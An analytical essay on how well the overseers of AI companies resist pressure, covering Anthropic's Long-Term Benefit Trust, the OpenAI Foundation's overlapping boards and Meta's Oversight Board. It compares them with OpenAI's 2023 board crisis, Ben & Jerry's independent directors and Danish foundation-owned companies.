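Founders have the most opportunities to influence the people who oversee them. They often choose the first overseers, and they speak with authority about what the company's mission means. At Anthropic, they also elect three of the seven directors. The trustees elect the other four, but for one of those seats they need the consent of a committee that includes Daniela Amodei.

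Investors can apply pressure even without votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A director who wanted to delay a profitable model might worry about losing some of that funding as well as the sales. Employees who own shares also lose money when a release is late, and they can threaten to leave, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

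Governments can press a company to be more cautious or less. *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026) describes two disputes from that year. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic's technology after a standoff over its military uses, and an export directive temporarily stopped the company from selling two of its strongest models to foreigners. Trustees whose main jobs depend on good relations with officials may feel such pressure personally.

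Management also controls most of what trustees and directors know. It can describe a serious problem as routine or report it a day before the vote. This influence is hard to resist because they may not notice it.

### Choosing the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year of searching and interviews. They were Jason Matheny of RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, another charity. The board's choice has lasting effects because trustees elect their own successors.

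At least two of the five had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and Anthropic's leaders were close to it too, as TheWrap noted that December. Shared beliefs can make trustees take the mission seriously, but can also stop them from noticing mistakes they share with the founders. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, sees this risk across Silicon Valley. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, she warns that people in an echo chamber may sincerely believe their work benefits humanity and never ask how to measure the benefit.

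Kevin Frazier, the Texas legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five individuals is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in choosing the first trustees might help preserve the mission but also raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

The company still has some influence over new appointments. The trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about candidates and consider their views, according to Morley and colleagues. In Anthropic's announcement of his appointment as a trustee, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, mentioned his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei. The chief executive has no known veto, but the trustees might drop a candidate after he showed little enthusiasm, and nobody outside would find out.

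Outside nomination would make this harder. For example, a scientific academy and a consumer group could each propose three people for a vacancy, and the trustees would have to choose one of the six. The company could still comment on the candidates but could not keep every critic off the list. The nominators would also need to be independent, since one that relied on donations from Anthropic or its founders would add little protection.

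### Pay, gifts and later jobs

Trustees may not own Anthropic shares or receive a part of its profits. The company pays them only for their time and service, according to Anthropic's announcement that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined the Trust. A trustee therefore doesn't get richer if a risky model raises the share price. The announcement doesn't give the amount, which matters because a trustee can more easily give up a modest fee than one she lives on. It also matters whether the company can cut the fee of a trustee it dislikes.

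A rule about personal wealth does not cover the organisations that trustees run. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which will donate to philanthropic organisations. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected in late October, those shares would be worth $75 billion. The founders have also promised most of their wealth to charity. Shah runs a health charity and Fontaine a think tank, and a small part of this money could transform either organisation. The fund is separate from the Trust, so the trustees cannot award grants to their own organisations, but they could still hope for one. A rule against gifts to organisations led by current or recent trustees would remove that hope.

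Two of the first trustees left over actual or possible conflicts with other work. Matheny resigned in December 2023 to avoid any conflict with RAND's policy work. Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at a US government institute. Their resignations protected the Trust from suspicion of divided loyalty but also removed the two members who knew most about AI safety.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who became a trustee in January 2026, left to work for Anthropic itself. On 4 August that year the company named him its first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, one of the leaders he had overseen. There is no public evidence that he favoured Anthropic while he was a trustee. But later trustees will know that they might be offered such a job, and technology companies usually pay their executives partly in shares, which trustees are not allowed to own.

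A waiting period would weaken this incentive. In the United States, an accounting firm generally may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on the company's audit for that firm during the previous year. Anthropic could similarly promise not to hire anyone who had been a trustee in the past two years. This would occasionally prevent it from hiring a good executive, and some candidates might decline to become trustees.

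### Empty seats and missing expertise

The Trust has five seats but has not filled them all since December 2023. The table follows its membership up to 21 October 2026.

| Date | Change | Trustees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces Matheny, Bahl, Shah, Christiano and Robinson | 5 |
| December 2023 | Matheny leaves | 4 |
| April 2024 | Christiano leaves | 3 |
| June 2025 | Fontaine joins | 4 |
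| January 2026 | Cuéllar joins; Bahl and Robinson leave | 3 |
| July 2026 | Bernanke joins | 4 |
| August 2026 | Cuéllar leaves | 3 |
| October 2026 | Christopher Stubbs joins | 4 |

The trustees took 18 months to appoint anyone after Matheny left. According to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*, Anthropic said in July 2026 that it planned to add a fifth trustee. But Cuéllar's departure the next month left only three.

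Vacancies make a small body easier to influence. If the trustees decide by majority vote, someone who wants to control the Trust has to win over three trustees when all five seats are filled, but only two when two seats are empty. With four trustees, a tie can prevent a decision. A deadline for filling seats would help. For instance, an outside nominator could fill any seat the trustees had left empty for six months.

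By October 2026, Shah was the only original trustee left. The four trustees had experience between them in global health, national security, economics and physics. Stubbs, an astrophysicist at Harvard, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence.

Kingston, writing before Stubbs joined, thought the trustees' expertise covered foreign policy and economic disruption well, but alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and loss of control less well. Stubbs can probably judge a technical argument better than most trustees could, but his field is not AI safety either. A trustee does not need to be an AI researcher to take the danger seriously, and Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. But trustees who cannot evaluate a safety test themselves must rely on someone who can, and the most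 readily available experts work for the company.

The board has a similar gap, since neither member of its safety and risk committee is an AI researcher. According to Reuters, the members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs a drug company, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan does know how a regulated industry tests dangerous products, which is useful.

### How a short term can create dependence

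Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues say ensures that their peers re-evaluate them often. If a trustee stops reading her papers or begins to abuse her position, the others can decline to re-elect her without having to prove misconduct.

Trustees can also decline to re-elect a colleague who asks too many awkward questions, and outsiders may not be able to tell this from a voluntary departure. When Bahl and Robinson left, Anthropic (2026) announced that they had "concluded their terms", which would also be true of a trustee whose colleagues had refused to keep her. Bahl and Robinson both praised the company, and there is no sign that anyone forced them out.

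Even a small bias in these yearly votes adds up. Suppose an agreeable trustee has a 2% chance of losing her seat each year and a difficult one has a 10% chance. The agreeable trustee then has a 90% chance of keeping her seat through five votes (0.98⁵), compared with 59% for the difficult one (0.9⁵). Agreeable trustees would gradually make up more of the Trust even if nobody planned it. A trustee who understood this might also soften her objections to keep her seat.

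Formally, a trustee depends on the other trustees for re-election, not on the company. But if the duty to consult the chief executive about appointments also covers re-elections, he can comment every year on whether the people who oversee him should stay. His opinion would probably carry more weight with trustees who have to work with him.

A longer, non-renewable term would avoid this problem. Governors of the Federal Reserve, for example, serve 14-year terms and cannot be reappointed after a full one. The Trust could use five-year terms and replace one of its five members each year. A trustee would then have no reason to please anyone in order to stay. She might still think about her next job as her term ended, so the ban on hiring former trustees would become more important. A bad trustee could also stay much longer, unless someone had the power to remove her for misconduct.

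### Who can take the trustees to court

Only the company, the trustees, the founders and large outside investors can enforce the trust agreement. The investors must meet a 10% threshold. If that means 10% of the general vote, a group of investors would need roughly a quarter of the votes that the founders don't hold, since those make up about 39% of the total.

Nearly everyone on this list is more likely to sue trustees for doing too much than for doing too little. The founders and investors would have an obvious reason to object if the trustees elected directors who blocked every new model. But if the trustees approved whatever the chief executive wanted, the company would be unlikely to sue them for neglecting their duty. A fellow trustee might sue if she could act alone, but she would be suing the people who vote on her re-election, and if she lost her seat, she might also lose the right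 to continue the case.

A lawsuit would work best against a clear breach, such as a trustee secretly buying shares. Showing that trustees had failed to balance profit and public benefit responsibly would be much harder, because reasonable people disagree about what that requires. An amendment could also let an independent person enforce the agreement on the public's behalf. That person would have a reason to sue over neglect.

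Anthropic kept the trust agreement private for the Trust's first three years. During that time, outsiders could not check how the trustees voted, whether they could dismiss a fellow trustee mid-term, which conflicts the rules covered, or exactly what an investor could sue them for. Bilanz still called the Trust opaque on 22 October 2026, days before the company filed a version of the agreement with its prospectus.

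The filing lets outsiders check the rules but not how people use them. The public does not learn when the company refuses a request for information, what the trustees advise, or whether the chief executive has objected to a candidate.

### OpenAI's overlapping boards

Anthropic's trustees are separate from the company and may hear too little about it. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI's company board, so they hear a great deal about the business. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and, since 9 September 2026, Christiano.

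The overlap weakens the Foundation's power to refuse consent. If the company asks to change its mission, for example, nine of the people considering the request may already have supported it as directors of the company. On safety and security issues the conflict is smaller, at least on paper, because the company's directors must also consider only the mission. The conflict matters more when these directors decide whether something is a safety issue, or how much money and staff the Foundation needs to oversee them.

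Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also gains from those profits because it owns about 26% of OpenAI. When the company's value rises by $100 billion, the Foundation becomes about $26 billion richer and can give more to charity. Even Kolter and Christiano might find that a good reason to allow a release. Anthropic avoided this problem by giving its Trust a share with no economic rights.

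A director who sits on both boards owes full loyalty to each. Delaware's Supreme Court held this for people who serve two companies in *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). When the interests of the two bodies differ, the usual solution is recusal, meaning the director takes no part in the decision.

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it said that only directors without a financial stake could vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with its mission. In March 2024, after an inquiry into Sam Altman's dismissal and return, it announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy.

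Recusal works best when a conflict concerns one deal and a few people. The *OpenAI Report Card* reports that OpenAI made a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after signing its agreement with California, and that Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in Cerebras. The other directors could have assessed that contract without them. The report card calls this and similar deals self-dealing. It shows that the directors had an interest in the deals, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI paid too much.

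The same method cannot fix the overlap between the boards. If all nine directors stepped aside, Kolter and Christiano would have to make the Foundation's decision alone. That might still be better than letting the nine approve their own request. The Foundation could make the two a permanent committee for such requests, with its own lawyer.

Adding directors who are independent of the company's board would be a more lasting solution. If the Foundation's board stayed at 11 seats, it would need six of them for a majority, four more than it has now. In July 2026 OpenAI appointed two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. If it had appointed them only to the Foundation's, the Foundation would already have four of the six.

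Some overlap between the boards helps the Foundation's directors find out what the company is doing, but they can get much of this information without a vote on the company's board. Christiano attends that board's meetings as a non-voting observer, and Kolter may attend them too. As observers, they can hear the company's plans without sharing responsibility for them.

### The money behind Meta's Oversight Board

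Meta created its Oversight Board to review decisions about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram. The board's members are not trustees, but a separate trust formally appoints them and pays for their work, which makes it harder for Meta to punish the board by cutting its budget.

Meta put $130 million into the trust that funds its Oversight Board in 2019, enough for about six years, and promised another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take the money back. Under the board's charter, members' pay also may not depend on what they decide. Members can therefore rule against Meta without worrying about their pay.

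As the trust's money runs down, Meta regains influence because it decides whether to pay more. Requiring the next payment two or three years before the money runs out would be safer, because a dispute could not then close the board immediately. Meta also chose the first trustees, so the trust did not begin entirely outside its influence.

Changing the charter requires the consent of a majority of the trustees, a majority of the board's members, and Meta. Meta therefore can't weaken the charter without the board's agreement, whereas a large enough majority can override Anthropic's trustees. But the board can't give itself more power without Meta's agreement, so it may be stuck with a narrow role. Its protection has also been tested under less pressure than an AI company's overseers might face, since a ruling on a single post costs Meta far less than delaying a major AI model would cost its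 developer.

### Trustees with too much freedom

Overseers who are hard to influence are also hard to correct. If most of Anthropic's trustees became convinced that any further AI development was wrong, or that humanity needed the next model as fast as possible, they could elect directors and choose successors who agreed with them. They would face no pressure from voters or a falling share price to change course.

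Several rules limit the risk of undue influence. The trustees' purpose covers more than the mission, and their directors must judge each decision for themselves. The duty to consult the company can also help. Listening to people who know the business keeps the trustees from becoming isolated, though it also exposes them to influence.

Removal is the strongest remedy, but its effect depends on who can remove trustees and for what reasons. If the founders or investors could dismiss trustees at will, they could quickly remove an eccentric one, but also anyone who delayed a profitable model. Meta's charter handles this well because it lets the trustees remove a board member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for the way she decided a case. An AI company could adopt the same rule and let a court or an independent panel decide whether misconduct had taken place, since an opponent could use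 a minor breach as a pretext. Honest trustees with bad judgement would still stay in office until their terms ended.

Outside nomination also helps against both dangers, because neither the company nor a like-minded group of trustees could fill every vacancy with people it favored. Several nominators with different interests would protect the Trust better than a single nominator, which might have strong views.

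Published reasons make it easier to tell good judgement from either kind of failure. The trustees could explain why they appointed or removed a director, and report each year how many requests for information the company refused. They could leave out trade secrets and security details, or publish sensitive material later. A trustee who disagreed should be able to publish a dissent, as judges do. The reports would be less useful if the trustees wrote them mainly to please the company or the public. But a chief executive would have more reason to hesitate before pressuring a trustee if he knew the trustee might describe it in public.

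Staff who work only for the overseers would help most against management's control of information. Anthropic's trustees can ask to use the company's resources, but an employee who helps them may worry about how her manager will react. Specialists who worked for the trustees could repeat a safety test or notice what a briefing had left out. They could also tell the trustees when a fear was unfounded, which would help if the trustees had become too attached to their own theory. They would still need access to the company's models, and the same rules on gifts and later jobs should apply to them.

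If such a staff needed $10 million a year and a fund could safely pay out 4% annually, a permanent endowment would take $250 million, which is less than 0.02% of Anthropic's expected value at listing. The fund would have to avoid Anthropic shares so that funding for the people checking the company's releases didn't depend on its share price.

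## How have oversight bodies of this kind fared in practice?

Anthropic's trustees have never had an open conflict with the company, so evidence on whether such bodies can withstand pressure has to come from other organizations. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and took him back within days. The independent directors of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept their powers for two decades, until most of them lost their seats under a new owner's rules. In Denmark, foundations have controlled large companies for generations.

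### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 no investor could remove a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, and the directors chose their own successors. Three of the six directors worked for the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were outsiders. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

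Brockman resigned the same day, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard the news only shortly before the public did. By Monday it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever and Murati, then signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned.

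Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers joined. The old directors won concessions in the negotiations, as Altman stayed off the board until the following March and accepted an outside investigation.

Few people disputed the directors' legal right to dismiss Altman, but the directors did not control what made the company valuable. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the company by hiring the same staff. Employees complained in their letter that the directors had described the company's destruction as "consistent with the mission". The directors could have refused to give in, but the research would probably have continued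 at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to put humanity first.

The employees also had money at stake. Many were about to sell shares in a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. Once Microsoft had made its offer, even an employee who agreed with the directors had reason to sign, because her shares might become worthless if her colleagues left. The number of signatures is therefore a poor measure of how many employees thought Altman was in the right.

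### Could better preparation have saved the board?

In 2026, several of the people involved testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Sutskever said he had thought about his concerns for roughly a year before Altman's dismissal. According to Newsday, Toner said that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point, and that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single cause. Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

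The directors also knew little about the business. According to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) report from the trial, Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and she was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and said the board had given him little justification, according to Quartz (2026). He also denied trying to deceive the directors and blamed misunderstandings.

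All of these witnesses had personal interests. Sutskever and Murati had both founded rival companies, which might have made them more willing to criticise Altman. But Sutskever also estimated his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), so he could lose a lot of money by damaging the company. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May. His case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

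The outside investigation, by the law firm WilmerHale, ended in March 2024. It found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal, as Stokel-Walker notes. This fits the later testimony, but the two explanations overlap, because a board that cannot rely on what its chief executive says cannot supervise safety either.

According to OpenAI's summary of the investigation into Altman's removal, the directors had acted within their authority, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They had also acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or giving Altman a chance to respond. The board that replaced them oversaw the investigation, and OpenAI published only the summary.

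The summary supports the view that the directors prepared badly. Sutskever had spent a year considering the problem, yet employees received one vague sentence of explanation. The directors had not secured the lasting support of Murati, whom they put in charge. If she and Sutskever had said publicly in 2023 what they said under oath in 2026, some employees might have hesitated to sign.

The opposing view is that no preparation would have been enough. If the directors had consulted Microsoft or the staff, Altman would probably have found out and organised his defence first. Publishing the evidence could have exposed people who had spoken in confidence and invited a lawsuit. A better explanation would not have rescued the share sale or stopped Microsoft from hiring. Sutskever changed sides within three days even though he knew the evidence as well as anyone.

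With a few more weeks of preparation, the directors would probably have won better terms, perhaps including a different chief executive whom the staff could accept. To win outright, they would have needed to start years earlier. The board could have insisted on a contract that limited Microsoft's right to use the technology or hire the staff if the two organisations fell out. It could also have replaced the three directors who left earlier in 2023.

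This case most closely resembles the situation of today's AI companies. Anthropic's main investors include Google and Amazon, which also supply computing power and could hire its staff. OpenAI's Foundation can still replace the whole board, but employees can still leave. The events of 2023 are weaker evidence about narrower powers, because dismissing a popular chief executive threatens everyone's job and shares at once, whereas delaying one model does not. OpenAI's safety committee has reportedly obtained such delays without a revolt.

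### The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's

Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000, according to Legal Newsline. The ice cream maker had campaigned on social issues since the 1980s, and its founders wanted this to continue. So the merger agreement, included in co-founder Ben Cohen's *Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), gave the brand its own board of 11. Seven were independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever agreed to elect those successors, and to remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to.

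The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and for the integrity of the brand. It could stop the brand's chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if a majority reasonably judged that this would damage the brand's essential character. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and made the final decision on the annual business plan. It also chose, paid and dismissed the brand's chief executive, after consulting a committee of the board.

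Unilever's lawyer, Ronald Soiefer, said of the deal, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." For about 20 years he seemed to be right. According to Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court filing made with the independent directors, the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and banned genetically modified ones. These disputes harmed Unilever far less than later ones did.

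In July 2020 Ben & Jerry's board resolved to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever resisted for a year before Ben & Jerry's announced the decision in July 2021. Gioino reports that several American states sold investments in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total, and that its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. The value fell partly because investors disliked Unilever's attempt to buy a large healthcare business that winter.

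In June 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to its local licensee, Avi Zinger, who could go on selling in the settlements. The directors sued to block the sale, arguing that it breached the merger agreement, according to Fortune (2022). The board's power over licensing applied to actions by the brand's chief executive, but Unilever had made this deal itself. When the two sides settled that December, Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to make payments to human rights groups and Palestinian farmers, but the sale remained in effect.

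The dispute soon resumed. The directors allege that Unilever blocked four statements about Gaza and a post criticising Donald Trump, and that Unilever executive Peter ter Kulve told Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, "You need to fix your board." In March 2025 Unilever told the directors that it intended to replace Stever. According to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*, Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says Stever resigned voluntarily.

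In December 2025 Unilever turned its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, with ter Kulve as chief executive. Within days Magnum introduced a code of conduct for Ben & Jerry's independent directors and a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. The limit ended the terms of three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight directors had gone, leaving two with links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

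Magnum argues that the directors became "ineligible" (ConfectioneryNews, *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle*, 2026). The directors reply that this amounts to removing them, and that only a majority of them could request removal. If Magnum is right, Unilever's promise never to remove a director protected them only until someone changed the qualifications for the job.

### What the courts have decided so far

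On 21 August 2026 a federal judge in New York, Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the directors' current lawsuit and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors had no right to sue on the company's behalf. According to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026), the case continues over payments due under the 2022 settlement and over the new eligibility rules, which the directors are challenging.

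The merger agreement makes this result less surprising. Its enforcement section lists who may sue over which promises. Former directors may sue over their own removal, which is sensible because the people with most reason to complain are no longer on the board. But it names nobody who can enforce the board's powers over the social mission.

The agreement gives two named people the right to sue Unilever at Unilever's expense, but only over matters such as staff benefits, the living wage policy and a $5 million fund for small suppliers. People seem to have misunderstood this from the beginning. In April 2000 Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could do so if Unilever broke the agreement, and presented this as a guarantee of the social mission.

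Magnum has since alleged, in a filing of 4 September, that Mittal appointed friends to the board and directed about $350,000 from the brand's charitable foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to News India Times' *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry’s Chair Anuradha Mittal Fostered Toxic Culture*. Her lawyer called the allegations intimidation and said Unilever had once dismissed the same ones as slander. No court has decided whether they are true. Independent directors who choose their own successors have more opportunity for this sort of conduct, so the dispute is partly about who may investigate them.

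Mittal is also suing for defamation. On 28 October a judge in California said he was unlikely to dismiss that case but might transfer it to New York (Eslinger 2026, *Unilever May Get Suit By Ex-Ben & Jerry's Chair Moved To NY*). The founders have explored a buyout that would give employees a share of the company, but Magnum says the brand is not for sale.

Ben & Jerry's still campaigns. In Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight* (2026), a spokesperson listed the brand's recent stands on immigration enforcement and voting rights. The brand also launched a flavour with an anti-authoritarian theme. Cohen still considers it silenced. Both descriptions can be accurate, because an owner can allow campaigns it finds harmless and block the rest. An AI company could similarly keep publishing safety research while abandoning the one commitment that delayed its products.

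Anthropic's trustees are in a stronger position than these directors were, because they elect a majority of the company's board and no single owner can rewrite its rules. The OpenAI Foundation can refuse bylaw changes that particularly harm its special stock. But an AI company would face the same drafting problems. Founders should make sure a ban on removing overseers also covers new age limits, term limits and codes of conduct, and that overseers can sue to protect their powers as well as their seats.

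### Danish companies controlled by foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that owns a controlling stake in a business. It has no owners, so nobody can vote its board out, and its founder cannot take the property back. The board must follow the charter, in which the founder states the foundation's purpose. Typical purposes are the company's survival, philanthropy and support for the founder's family, according to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022), which summarises a talk by Steen Thomsen, the leading researcher on foundation-owned companies. Such companies account for about a tenth of private business in Denmark.

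The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of insulin and weight-loss drugs, must provide a stable basis for the company and support science and humanitarian work. It holds a little over a quarter of the shares but about three quarters of the votes, and its charter forbids it to sell the class of shares that gives it this control. A later foundation board would therefore have to refuse even an excellent offer for the company.

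Under Danish law, a foundation's board can propose a change to its charter, but it needs permission from the state, which for most of these foundations means the Danish Business Authority. Officials are most reluctant to allow changes to the founder's purpose, and generally do so only if that purpose has become impossible or clearly unsuitable to carry out. Like the independent judge in the earlier worked example, the official who decides gains nothing from the change.

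Charters can be amended when circumstances change. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own more than half of Carlsberg's shares, which limited how much new capital the brewer could raise. In 2007 the foundation obtained an amendment that required it to keep a majority of the votes but only a quarter of the capital. Carlsberg issued new shares the next year to help pay for a large acquisition, and the foundation kept control.

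These foundations can also use their power successfully. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to a competitor, its foundation asked to replace many more directors than the company's board wanted. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair became chair of the company's board. The foundation had the votes, and the company's researchers did not threaten to leave. But the foundation was trying to improve the business, so employees and investors had less to fear than at OpenAI.

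### What the studies of foundation ownership found

Economists had expected foundation-owned companies to do badly. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) gives two reasons: board members who do not profit from the company may monitor it less carefully, and a company that cannot freely sell shares may lack the capital to grow. A possible advantage is that owners with a long horizon can support research that takes years to produce returns.

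*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen 1996), the first large comparison, used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992. It found that foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those with private owners or dispersed stockholders, although they had been expected to do worse.

A later project mapped all of Denmark's industrial foundations and their companies using official records and other business data. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that these companies changed owners much less often than others, replaced managers less often, borrowed less and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour. In Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Thomsen said the biggest surprise was that industrial foundations last five times longer than other types of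 companies.

Thomsen attributes the long lives of foundation-owned companies to owners who care more about whether a company thrives than about its short-term profits. But founders choose which companies to give to a foundation, and they rarely choose one that is failing. Suppose that 80% of new companies last five years and the other 20% last 50, whoever owns them. The average is 14 years. If founders give only the lasting companies to foundations, foundation-owned companies will last more than three and a half times as long as the average company, even though foundation ownership has no effect.

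The long lives of foundation-controlled companies are also partly a result of their rules. Many ordinary companies disappear when a buyer pays their stockholders well and absorbs the business, but a foundation's charter may forbid such a sale. A fairer test would follow similar companies of the same age and industry from the day some of them came under a foundation's control. Even that test would not account for why some founders chose foundation control and others did not.

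Companies controlled by foundations also help fund research on the subject. For example, the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes a project that the foundation supports. This funding does not prove bias, and Thomsen himself warns in *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* that the model requires exceptional leadership and robust governance.

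The safest conclusion is that a company can prosper for decades under owners who answer to a charter instead of investors. The studies measure profits, debt and survival, so they provide much less evidence about whether such owners would give up profit for safety. A charter that requires a board to preserve the company could even push an AI developer to keep up with reckless rivals. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg also grew over many decades, largely from their own earnings, whereas AI companies need outside capital far more quickly.

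### Why the outcomes differed

| | OpenAI's board, 2023 | Ben & Jerry's independent directors | Danish foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Came from Microsoft and other investors | Under the owner's control | Dividends, with most of the votes in the cases of Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg |
| Staff | Nearly all backed the chief executive | The chief executive reportedly cooperated with the directors, and then lost his job | Seldom asked to choose sides |
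| Information | Poor, by a director's own account | Restricted by the owner, the directors allege | Often good, since foundations can place their own people on company boards |
| Public supervision | Two attorneys general, with no visible part in the five days | None apart from the courts | A state authority that must approve charter changes |
| Mission | To benefit humanity | A social mission that could "evolve" | Usually to preserve the company and fund stated causes |

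Control of money is the explanation that best fits the three outcomes. The Danish foundations controlled their own money and kept their power, while the OpenAI and Ben & Jerry's boards depended on others' money and lost theirs. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, and the Danish foundations also faced milder disputes. But it is easy to see how money decided the other two disputes. Microsoft could pay OpenAI's employees to leave, and Unilever could withhold funds from the Ben & Jerry's foundation and replace the brand's chief executive.

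Staff loyalty mattered mainly where the staff were hard to replace. It ended the dispute at OpenAI because few people could do the same work. At Ben & Jerry's, the chief executive's cooperation did little to help the directors, since Unilever could find someone else to run the brand. AI companies still rely on researchers who are hard to replace, so overseers there need to explain their reasons to the researchers before a crisis.

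Better information would have helped OpenAI's directors more than those of Ben & Jerry's. Toner and her colleagues struggled to learn what their company was doing, and then to persuade others that they had grounds to act. The Ben & Jerry's directors knew what Unilever had sold in 2022 but had no way to stop the sale.

Public supervision is slow. No attorney general could have investigated Altman's dismissal in five days, and the Ben & Jerry's lawsuit has lasted two years without a trial. Slowness is not a problem when the authority has a veto, because a change cannot take effect until it agrees. If Magnum had needed a public official's consent to change the eligibility rules, the independent directors would have kept their seats during the dispute.

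Overseers win support more easily when their mission is clear. Anyone can check whether a foundation still controls a brewery. OpenAI's directors had to defend humanity's interests in general, and the reason they gave for firing Sam Altman mentioned neither humanity nor safety. The Ben & Jerry's directors had a mission broad enough to cover the Middle East, which many customers and state governments did not think was an ice cream maker's business. An AI company's overseers would find it easier to win support if they were enforcing a specific promise, such as one tied to a published test that a model had failed, because employees and investors would have known about the promise before it worked against their interests.
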